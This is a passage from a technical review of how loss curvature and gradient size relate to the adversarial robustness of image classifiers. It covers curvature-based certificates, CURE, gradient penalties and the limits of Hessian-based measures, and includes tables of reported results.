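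Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search over η with a closed formula, the same one that followed from the theorem of Mustafa and colleagues for constant K. They evaluate it for each rival class and use the smallest result as the certificate. K now bounds how much the gradient of the margin can change per unit of distance from x. This definition doesn't require second derivatives, so it covers some activation functions whose slope is continuous but has a kink. It still excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

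Their method computes K one layer at a time. Suppose one part of the network has slope at most L₁ and curvature at most K₁, and the next part has limits L₂ and K₂. The curvature of the two parts together is at most

L₂K₁ + K₂L₁²

The first term is the bending in the first part, multiplied by the slope of the second. The second term is the bending in the second part, multiplied by L₁ squared for the same reason that H = JᵀSJ contains J twice. Repeating this step covers a network of any depth, including convolutional networks and networks with skip connections. Better estimates of the slopes improve K.

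On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues compared networks trained with a penalty on K against two earlier methods that control only slopes. CRM penalises a limit on the slope during training, and SLL builds the network from layers that can't stretch any distance. The columns on the right give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 distances:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
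| Convolutional | normal | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | CRM | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Convolutional | curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected | CRM | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| Slope-limited layers | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Slope-limited layers | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

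The curvature penalty raised certified accuracy in all three comparisons, by up to 17 percentage points. But the convolutional network lost 19 points of ordinary accuracy compared with normal training, and the certified distances are small. A distance of 0.14 is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness levels.

The same limit K can also prove that a network is vulnerable. If the margin is steep and can't flatten out quickly, it must reach zero within a certain distance. This argument works when ‖∇M‖² is at least 2K·M, and the distance is then

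(‖∇M‖ − √(‖∇M‖² − 2K·M)) / K

For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.2% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues proved in this way that 645 of the 10,000 test images have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.14. The network's accuracy under the best possible attack of that size is therefore at most 49.7% and, by the robustness certificates, at least 47.2%. An ordinary attack had already lowered the accuracy to 48.5%, which is a tighter upper bound than the proofs of vulnerability gave.

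### Partial ways around the smoothness requirement

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi replace the margin with a quadratic function that provably lies below it throughout a ball around the input. The distance from the input to the nearest point where this function reaches zero is a certificate if that point lies within the ball. An efficient method can find this distance even when the function is not convex. Over 150 MNIST images, the average certificate was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, an earlier method that bounds the activations. The curvature here comes from the chosen quadratic function, not from the network's Hessian.

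Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the network's decisions, works for networks of any depth. For two classes, Singla and Feizi prove that noise with standard deviation σ keeps every eigenvalue of the averaged decision's Hessian between −1/σ² and 1/σ², even if the network uses ReLUs. Any certificate based on this limit applies to the averaged classifier, not to the original network.

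*Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that lower curvature of the loss makes a network's internal features more stable under Gaussian noise. This guarantee is probabilistic, so it doesn't limit the effect of the worst possible change. For CIFAR-10, noise of length 1 typically moves the input by about 0.02 along any one fixed direction. If the decision boundary were flat and 0.05 away, this noise would cross it about 0.3% of the time, whereas an attacker could cross it with a change one-twentieth as long.

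### Exact distances inside a linear region

The borders that invalidate the curvature bounds also make a simpler calculation possible. Inside a linear region the margin has no curvature, so Croce and colleagues compute two distances from first derivatives alone. If k is the predicted class, the distance to the decision boundary, assuming that the logits continue in straight lines, is

d_D = min over rivals j of (z_k − z_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖

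The distance to the nearest border of the region is

d_B = min over hidden units of |t| / ‖∇t‖

where t is the sum that enters the unit, before the ReLU. If d_D is no larger than d_B, it is the exact distance to the nearest wrong answer. The straight-line calculation is correct everywhere within d_B of the input, so the boundary point it finds is real and no other boundary point is closer. If d_B is smaller, the prediction can't change within d_B, but the calculation doesn't settle what happens beyond it. The ℓ∞ version replaces the lengths in the denominators with sums of absolute values.

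In the small network from the first section, the input x = 0.7 is 0.2 from the decision boundary and 0.3 from the nearest border, so the distance to a wrong answer is exactly 0.2. In the border example, the straight-line distance is 1.9 but the nearest border is 0.1 away, so the guaranteed distance is 0.1. The SoftPlus bound approached this same value as β grew.

For normally trained networks, the border of the linear region is almost always closer to the image than the decision boundary is. Using a network with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues obtained the exact ℓ2 distance for 1.1% of German traffic sign images and for less than 0.4% of images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They then trained networks with a penalty that pushes both the region borders and the decision boundary away from the training images. The share rose to more than 99% on the traffic signs and 11% on Fashion-MNIST,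 but only to 0.2% on MNIST. For convolutional networks, it stayed below 0.1% on all three datasets, even with the penalty. Checking neighbouring regions as well can improve the lower bound, but takes more computation.

Where the exact distance is available, it can be used to measure how much attacks overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues compared it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a leading method at the time for finding small adversarial changes, on 12,596 traffic sign images. The attack's change was at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 images and at least 20% larger for 1,145. The attack took about four and a half hours, while computing the exact distances and lower bounds took 28 minutes.

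## Does training for low curvature make classifiers more robust?

Training for low curvature can make a classifier more robust, but mainly when it also makes the loss less steep. In experiments published between 2018 and 2024, penalizing the curvature or the gradient usually provided most of the robustness that adversarial training does. Networks with lower curvature than ordinary ones but equally large gradients were hardly more robust.

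### How adversarial training changes the loss

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them on adversarial examples for 10 to 20 more passes through the data. Starting from finished networks let them separate the effect of these examples from other changes that occur when a network trains from scratch. For each network, they computed a curvature profile, which is all the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, sorted by size and averaged over 100 random test images. They used finite differences, so the profile describes finite-scale curvature. For an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and the extra training reduced them sharply.

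The next table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 levels. FGSM takes one step, moving every colour value by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss according to the gradient. The other attacks are versions of PGD, which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

| Attack | Before the extra training | After it |
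|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, the 20-step attack was far stronger than the one-step attack because the gradient changed between steps. After the extra training, the additional steps lowered accuracy by only four points. If the loss were exactly linear over the permitted range, a single full step along the signs of the gradient would maximize it, so more steps would not help. The average alignment between the gradient and the leading eigenvector of the Hessian also rose from 0.43 to 0.90 with the extra training, which are the figures given in the previous section.

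Low curvature and robustness appeared together, but adversarial training also changes other things, including the length of the gradient. To test whether low curvature caused the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples.

### CURE: a direct penalty on curvature

Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularisation), builds its penalty in four steps:

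1. Take the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H as the quantity to reduce. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, because zᵀH²z averages to the trace of H².
2. Estimate Hz with the finite difference described earlier, over the step hz.
3. Instead of averaging over many directions, use only the signs of the gradient, rescaled to length one. The few large eigenvalues make most random directions uninformative, and earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient.
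4. Drop the factor 1/h² and add γ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖² to the ordinary loss, where g is the gradient of the loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the factor 1/h², the penalty is about h² times the squared curvature ‖Hz‖². Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h from 0 to its final value over the first five of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), so the penalty grew gradually. Each entry in the table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN.

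| Dataset and network | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9%, 0.0% | 81.2%, 36.3% | 79.4%, 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28×10 | 94.6%, 0.0% | 83.1%, 41.4% | 87.3%, 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 96.3%, 0.9% | 91.1%, 28.4% | 93%, 33% |

The paper's abstract calls this robustness "on par with adversarial training", which is too generous for the first row, where adversarial training withstood the attack on a fifth more images than CURE. The paper's later description, "slightly worse", fits the other two rows better. The adversarial training figures also came from earlier publications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, CURE brought a network that was defenceless after normal training to 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training.

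Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap could come from effects beyond the second derivative or from a poor choice of γ and h. They concluded that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks and isn't just a by-product. During CURE training, curvature fell as accuracy under attack rose, and the final curvature profile resembled that of the adversarially trained network.

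The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Inside a linear region H = JᵀSJ, so halving every logit gradient while keeping the probabilities the same divides the Hessian by four and halves the gradient of the loss. A network can therefore lower the penalty by making its logits less steep, which increases the distance to the decision boundary if the margins don't shrink as much. CURE's robustness gains could come from these smaller gradients rather than from the lower curvature itself.

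### How a flat loss can hide gradients from an attack

Accuracy under attack overstates robustness if the attack misses adversarial examples. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail when the gradient is tiny or misleading, even if a small change to the input would cause a misclassification. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

A very confident network can have low curvature without being robust. Multiplying both logits in the earlier two-class example by 10 leaves the decision boundary where it is. But at an input that had margin 2, it reduces the length of the gradient from 0.596 to about 0.0000001 and the curvature from 2.62 to about 0.000005. The loss is now almost flat around the input, although the classifier is exactly as fragile as before. In exact arithmetic, an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient would still work, but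 on a computer, rounding errors can corrupt numbers this small and point the attack in a wrong direction. An attack on the difference between logits avoids these errors because that difference doesn't flatten out.

Gradients can also be misleading when the loss is flat at the image but steep a short distance away. Training on one-step adversarial examples sometimes produces such networks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports this failure in an image classifier that had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack but 9.8% under a 100-step attack. Low curvature over the whole range of permitted perturbations would help here, because the gradient at the image would then remain a reliable guide.

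To check for hidden gradients, researchers use longer attacks, attacks that need no gradients, and adversarial examples made for a different network. If one of these succeeds where the standard attack fails, the standard result overstated the network's robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first two checks on their wide CURE network, and neither revealed hidden gradients. The network's accuracy was 41.4% after 20 attack steps and 41.1% after either 40 or 100. It was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates the attack direction from the network's outputs alone.

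AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, has become the usual standard for testing robustness. It combines two gradient attacks that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a gradient-free attack called Square. AutoAttack can find adversarial examples that even a 50-step attack with ten restarts misses. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports results for both on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network had 51.8% accuracy under the 50-step attack and 48.3% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of a network trained with a faster method called GAT fell from 53.3% to 48.0%, so GAT's apparent advantage disappeared.

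### Separating curvature from slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, addressed the confusion between slope and curvature with a new measure. Normalised curvature is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian divided by the length of the gradient:

C = ‖H‖ / ‖g‖

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales H and g by the same factor, so C stays the same.

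For a two-class softmax classifier, let p be the probability of the true class and a the difference between the two logit gradients. Inside a linear region, the Hessian has norm p(1 − p)‖a‖² and the gradient has length (1 − p)‖a‖. Dividing the Hessian norm by the gradient length cancels the factor 1 − p and gives C = p‖a‖. In the example where a has length 5, increasing the margin from 2 to 10 raises C from 4.4 to 5.0, while the Hessian norm falls from 2.62 to 0.0011.

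This cancellation probably accounts for a result that Srinivas and colleagues did not explain. On their standard network, the gradient and the Hessian were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, but normalised curvature, C, differed by only about 2.5%. Higher confidence on the training images could explain both large gaps and the similar one that Yao and colleagues found, but confidence affects C much less. C still depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling them in the example raises C from 4.4 to 9.8 without moving the decision boundary.

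To train low-curvature networks, Srinivas and colleagues derived an upper bound on C that adds up the curvature of each layer, multiplied by the steepest slopes of the layers up to and including it. The bound depends on the weights but not on any image, which makes it cheap to penalise. Three changes to the network keep it small:

- SoftPlus activations replace ReLUs. Subtracting log(2)/β makes each one zero at zero, and the network learns β under a penalty that favours small, smooth values.
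- Convolutions and fully connected layers can't stretch any distance.
- Each batch normalisation layer has a learned limit on its slope, which the training also penalises.

They compared these networks with several alternatives, all based on ResNet-18 and trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The standard network used SoftPlus with β = 1,000, which is almost a ReLU. The geometric columns give averages over test images, and the last two give accuracy under attacks of ℓ2 length 0.1 and 0.2.

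| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Attack of 0.1 | Attack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| SoftPlus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
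| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The SoftPlus and CURE networks offer something close to a controlled comparison because their Hessian norms are almost the same. Their accuracies under the smaller attack are 38.0% and 61.3%, and the main difference between them is that the CURE network's gradient is half as long. Low-curvature training cut the Hessian norm by a factor of five but raised accuracy by only about two points. Penalizing the gradient alone worked as well as CURE. These results are strong evidence that much of CURE's robustness came from smaller gradients.

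Lowering curvature does improve robustness once the gradient is small. Combining the gradient penalty with the low-curvature design reduced the Hessian norm by another factor of five, although the gradient became slightly longer. Accuracy under attack rose by 0.8 points for attacks of length 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. The benefit should grow with attack length, because the slope changes the loss in proportion to the length, while curvature changes it in proportion to the length squared.

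Srinivas and colleagues went further and called low curvature necessary for robustness. Their theorem says that a step of length r changes the loss by at most

r‖g‖(1 + ½rC exp(rC))

where C is now the largest normalised curvature within distance r. This is an upper bound, so it shows that a short gradient and low curvature are together enough to limit the change. It doesn't show that either is necessary. Multiplying the logits in the two-class example by 10 raises the curvature at the decision boundary from 6.25 to 625 and leaves every prediction the same. The bound is also loose: with C = 25 and r = 0.1, it allows a change about 16 times as large as the slope alone would produce.

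The ranking stayed the same under stronger attacks. Under a targeted version of one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, accuracy was 22% for the standard network, 24% for the low-curvature network, 50% for CURE, 52% for the low-curvature network with the gradient penalty and 55% for adversarial training. CURE combined with the gradient penalty reached 61%, though its accuracy on unaltered images was about one point lower than with adversarial training. The penalties can therefore beat adversarial training in some settings, but these attacks were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every colour value in a CIFAR image by 8 levels can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, nearly nine times the size of the largest attack in the table.

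CURE's speed advantage over adversarial training also shrank in this comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had counted two backward passes for CURE and about ten for a strong adversary. Srinivas and colleagues used only three attack steps in adversarial training, and CURE and adversarial training each took about 500 seconds per epoch. Their low-curvature network took 160 seconds, or 350 with the gradient penalty.

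### Penalising departures from a straight line

Local linearity regularisation penalises the difference between the loss and a linear approximation of it around each training image. Chongli Qin and colleagues proposed a regulariser of this kind in 2019. Srinivas and colleagues describe it as an implicit penalty on the Hessian.

A later version, due to Rocamora and colleagues, shows the connection. It picks two random points a and b within the permitted range around an image, and a random number α between 0 and 1. It then compares the loss at the mixture αa + (1 − α)b with the same mixture of the two losses, and squares the difference. The difference is zero if the loss is linear, and for a quadratic loss it is

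½α(1 − α)(a − b)ᵀH(a − b)

The calculation uses only values of the loss, so it works for ReLU networks and includes the effect of any borders between the points.

Training for straightness hasn't matched full adversarial training. In CIFAR-10 tests by You and Lee, one-step training with ELLE-A, a version of this regulariser, reached 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. One-step training with stronger random noise reached 45.2%, and ten-step adversarial training reached 48.3%. The tests didn't include Qin and colleagues' original method.

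### Penalising only the gradient

If smaller gradients account for most of the benefit, penalising the gradient directly should also make classifiers more robust. An attack that can change every feature by up to ε raises a linear loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added a multiple of this sum to the training loss of a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth GELU activations, and trained it on only unaltered ImageNet images. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, with the attack's limit ε in brightness levels.

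| Training | Unaltered | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty took 63% of the computation of adversarial training and achieved 92% of its robust accuracy at the largest size. Hidden gradients are unlikely to explain this accuracy. Doubling the length of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network were weaker against the penalized network than examples made for it directly.

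The four-level limit is the standard for ImageNet on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues identified adversarially trained Swin transformers as the state of the art. The large version classified 59.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

The two networks had similar curvature at the images themselves, so curvature there doesn't explain why adversarial training did better. Over 3,200 validation images, normalised curvature averaged 2.17 for the adversarially trained network and 2.15 for the network with the gradient penalty. The difference is smaller than the standard error of each average, about 0.03, and the order was reversed in another sample of 1,000 images. The Hessian norms were also close, at 0.75 and 0.79.

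As the input moved away from the image in the direction of an attack, curvature and gradient grew faster in the gradient-penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The gradient-penalised network's average local linearity error, the squared difference used by Rocamora and colleagues, was 2.3 times as large. Adversarial training therefore seems to flatten the loss over the whole range of the attack, while the gradient penalty acts mainly at the image. The accuracy gap between the networks also widened with attack size, from 0.4 to 4.5 points. These results are consistent with finite-scale curvature explaining part of the gap, but do not prove it.

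The same penalty failed on a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) both ways with each of three activation functions. The first figure in each entry is accuracy on unaltered images, and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 levels.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9%, 6.8% | 59.5%, 31.6% |
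| GELU | 60.3%, 30.0% | 59.3%, 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8%, 30.6% | 60.6%, 33.4% |

Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, so ordinary training isn't guaranteed to reduce a penalty on the gradient. Automatic differentiation ignores the jumps in the gradient that occur when units switch on or off, so each weight update omits part of its own effect on the gradient. A weaker penalty can still work on a nearly piecewise linear network, as it did on the SoftPlus network with β = 1,000 in the earlier comparison. At the strength needed to defend against large attacks, the penalty was more effective with smooth activations.

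Robustness can also improve without a direct penalty on the gradient's length or the curvature. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin transformer to have logit gradients that follow the edges in the image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.0%, compared with zero after normal training. The training directly constrained only the gradients' direction, though it may have indirectly reduced their length or the curvature.

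### An upper bound as a training loss

Later work changed the loss used in adversarial training. You and Lee replaced the loss on an adversarial example with an upper bound on it. If an attack changes the logits from z to z′, the new loss is at most

L(z) + (p − y)ᵀ(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

where p contains the original probabilities and y is the label vector. The bound follows from Taylor's theorem, because the largest eigenvalue of the softmax matrix S never exceeds one half. It treats the loss as a function of the logits, where cross-entropy is smooth, so it also holds when the input crosses borders in a ReLU network. In the cat, dog and fox example, suppose an attack swaps the logits of "cat" and "dog", from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2. The loss for the label "cat" rises from 0.41 to 1.41, and the bound is 1.49.

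The new loss raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 levels, from 48.3% to 49.9% with ten-step adversarial training and from 37.2% to 41.5% with FGSM-CKPT, a fast method. In both cases, the model lost some accuracy on unaltered images. With FGSM-RS, a one-step method that starts from a random point, robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee attribute these drops to the poor adversarial examples that FGSM-RS generates.

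You and Lee also averaged the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian over 1,000 test images, and found that it was generally smaller in networks trained with the new loss. They argue that the flatter loss contributes to the robustness. But the last term of the bound directly penalises how far an attack moves the logits, which would tend to lower both the eigenvalue and the attack's success. The smaller eigenvalue may therefore be another result of the training rather than the reason it works. The 2022 comparison separated slope from curvature, but You and Lee's data can't, because they don't report gradient lengths alongside the eigenvalues.

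### When more curvature in the activations helps

The March 2026 preprint *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* presents evidence that smoother activations don't always make networks more robust. It tests three smooth activation shapes, including SoftPlus and Swish, with an adjustable parameter that controls how sharply they bend near zero. After adversarial training, networks were most robust when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, which for SoftPlus means a sharpness parameter β between 16 and 40. The pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two architectures and three methods of adversarial training.

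On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with the best of these activations, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 51.7% for GELU. The authors trained each setting only once, so small differences along the curves could be chance. The largest second derivative also does not predict how the familiar activations rank. It is 1.0 for ELU, which is exponential below zero, and 0.8 for GELU. ELU is therefore slightly closer to the supposed optimum, but the ELU network reached only 43.1%.

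The preprint's explanation is that activations that bend too little leave the network almost linear and limit what it can learn, while those that bend too sharply make the loss landscape sharper. As evidence, it reports that the diagonal of the Hessian with respect to the weights is smallest in the same range, from 4 to 10, in networks trained without adversarial training. But these measurements don't show how the loss curves around an image in the robust networks, and an activation that bends more sharply need not make the loss curve more sharply in the input.

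## Does the Hessian of the loss describe the decision boundary?

The Hessian of the loss describes the decision boundary poorly. The boundary depends only on which logit is highest, whereas the Hessian also depends on how confident the softmax is. A network can become more or less confident without changing any decision. The boundary has its own curvature, which the softmax doesn't affect.

### Rescaling the logits

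In the two-class example, the logit gradients differ by a = (3, 4), and an input with margin 2 is 0.4 from the decision boundary. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number changes no decision and no distance, but it does change the loss and its derivatives:

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Gradient length | Largest eigenvalue of H | Eigenvalue divided by gradient length | Distance to the boundary |
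|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 1.83 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 2.62 | 4.40 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0011 | 0.03 | 25.0 | 0.4 |

The largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖a‖², where p is the probability of the predicted class. Larger logits raise ‖a‖² but lower 1 − p, so the eigenvalue first rises and then falls. For this input, it peaks at about 2.7, when the multiplier is 1.2. By this measure, the network in the last row is about 40 times flatter than the one in the first row, although they make identical decisions.

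The eigenvalue does carry some information about distance. Suppose the linear region extends to the decision boundary, which is D away. The margin M is then D‖a‖, and the eigenvalue is M²p(1 − p)/D². Since M²p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.44, an eigenvalue of λ implies

D ≤ 0.66/√λ

A large eigenvalue therefore means that the boundary is close. In the middle row of the table, the upper limit on the distance is 0.41, just above the true distance. In the last row it is 3.9, almost ten times the true distance. The boundary can be at any distance when the eigenvalue is small.

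The scale of the logits often changes in practice. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the logits reduces the loss on all of them, so further training tends to increase the network's confidence. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a trained network's probabilities more realistic, divides all the logits by one constant. This changes the input Hessian at almost every input but doesn't change any predicted class.

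### Why confident predictions look flat

For a correctly classified input, the gradient of the loss has length (1 − p)‖a‖. Both this length and the largest eigenvalue contain the factor 1 − p, which shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit added to a large margin. Scaling up the logits also makes the logit difference steeper, but ‖a‖ grows only in proportion to the logits while 1 − p falls exponentially, so the gradient and the eigenvalue both eventually shrink. This effect is called saturation, and it occurs because the predicted probability is so close to 1 that it barely responds to changes in the logits.

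Saturation can occur very near the boundary. In the original two-class network, an input 0.04 from the boundary has a margin of 0.2. If we multiply the logits by 100, the margin becomes 20. The loss gradient then has length 0.000001 and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 0.0005, but moving the input 0.04 toward the boundary still changes the prediction.

Dividing the eigenvalue by the gradient length gives the normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues, p‖a‖. This measure avoids saturation but rises with the scale of the logits, from 1.83 to 25.0 in the table. The last network has the highest normalised curvature of the three, even though it has the smallest eigenvalue.

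The margin divided by the length of its own gradient, which needs no second derivatives, is 0.4 in every row.

### Curvature and accuracy under attack in trained networks

Yao and colleagues also tested their eight CIFAR-10 networks, which differed only in batch size, against the one-step attack FGSM, with a limit of 0.02 on the change to each input feature. The table gives their results for test images:

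| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian | Gradient length | Accuracy under attack | Largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200.7 | 20.4 | 30.4% | 33 |
| 32 | 234.5 | 23.6 | 31.2% | 45 |
| 64 | 195.0 | 21.5 | 32.6% | 48 |
| 128 | 128.1 | 14.0 | 25.2% | 138 |
| 256 | 132.4 | 14.1 | 20.0% | 338 |
| 512 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 12.9% | 886 |
| 1,024 | 146.9 | 13.3 | 8.4% | 2,372 |
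| 2,048 | 240.2 | 18.1 | 3.8% | 3,769 |

As the batch size increased from 16 to 512, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and the gradient length both fell by half. Accuracy under attack fell by more than half, although accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.7% to 79.3%. At larger batch sizes, the eigenvalue rose again while accuracy under attack kept falling. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between this eigenvalue and accuracy under attack is only about 0.1.

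Yao and colleagues also concluded, after comparing batch sizes 32 and 512, that neither the input Hessian nor the gradient length tracked robustness. On training images, too, the eigenvalue fell from 2.69 to 1.97 as the batch size rose from 16 to 512, while accuracy under attack fell from 48.1% to 14.2%. In a second, deeper network, raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 lowered the eigenvalue on test images from 704 to 230 and accuracy under attack from 38% to 22%.

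A change of logit scale can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a network leaves its decision boundary in place. The large-batch networks probably had boundaries closer to the images, at least in the directions the attack used. Yao and colleagues suggest that these boundaries were "less stable", but they didn't measure distances to them. Differences in confidence could explain why the eigenvalue didn't indicate the large-batch networks' vulnerability, but normalised curvature might not have indicated it either. Dividing the reported eigenvalues by the reported gradient lengths gives values between 9.1 and 10.0 for all six batch sizes up to 512, though this is only a rough substitute for the average ratio across individual images.

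The weight Hessian followed robustness much more closely in this experiment. Its largest eigenvalue rose at every step and had a rank correlation of about −0.9 with accuracy under attack. Yao and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule, because the second derivatives with respect to the weights and the input can be unrelated even in a least-squares model. Batch size could also have affected the weight Hessian and robustness separately.

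### Flatness in the weights

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a connection between the weight Hessian and robustness, and find that it holds only near each input. They divide a network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a vector φ, and a last layer with weights w, which turns φ into logits. For one input, their measure of sharpness is the squared length of w times the trace of the Hessian with respect to w. With cross-entropy loss it has a closed form:

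κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

The sum is the trace of the softmax matrix S, so this measure saturates for confident predictions just as the input Hessian does.

To connect κ with input changes, Walter and colleagues treat a change in the features as an equivalent change in the last layer's weights. Suppose that the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and that φ always has a length of at least r. A change of length δ in the input then raises the loss by at most

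(L²/2r²) κδ² + Bδ³

where B depends on L, r and the size of the last layer, but not on κ. The second term limits the guarantee. If we allow the loss to rise by ε, then even κ = 0 guarantees only a distance of (ε/B)^(1/3). A flatter network therefore has a larger guaranteed distance, but only up to this maximum. The bound also assumes that the gradient with respect to w is zero at the input, which cross-entropy training approaches but never quite reaches.

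This theorem defines robustness as a limit on the increase in the loss, so multiplying the logits can increase the guaranteed distance without changing any decision. Walter and colleagues in effect tested this by multiplying the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors between 0.25 and 50, then measuring the loss along the path of a weak attack with a maximum ℓ2 length of 0.025. Their main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and three other architectures behaved the same way.

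Larger factors made the loss increase much less for most images. At a factor of 50, the loss in their example stayed almost constant along most of the path and then rose abruptly. Walter and colleagues call the flat part a basin and report that it is wider where the network is flatter. However, the logit-scale example suggests that widening the basin this way adds no robustness. In a two-class network, as the multiplier grows, the loss divided by the multiplier approaches a curve that is zero on the correct side of the decision boundary and rises on the wrong side. The edge of the basin therefore shifts towards the decision boundary, which does not move.

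A stronger attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 brightness levels, moved the input beyond that edge. Along the attack path, sharpness rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, although the loss was by then very high. Walter and colleagues identify the peak with the decision boundary and call the flat region behind it, where the network is confident in the wrong class, the "Uncanny Valley". In the two-class example, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian also peaks on the boundary and becomes tiny far from it on either side. Low curvature at an input therefore doesn't indicate that the prediction is correct.

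### The curvature of the boundary itself

A decision boundary can be curved, like the surface of a ball, or flat, like a wall. To measure this geometric curvature for classes i and j, let F = z_i − z_j. The boundary between them is part of the surface where F = 0, and the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to that surface.

Suppose a point moves along the surface at unit speed, in direction v. F stays at zero, so its second derivative along the path is zero too. That derivative has two parts: vᵀHess(F)v, from the curvature of F, and the path's acceleration multiplied by the slope of F. The path must therefore bend towards one side of the surface at the rate

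κ(v) = vᵀ Hess(F) v / ‖∇F‖

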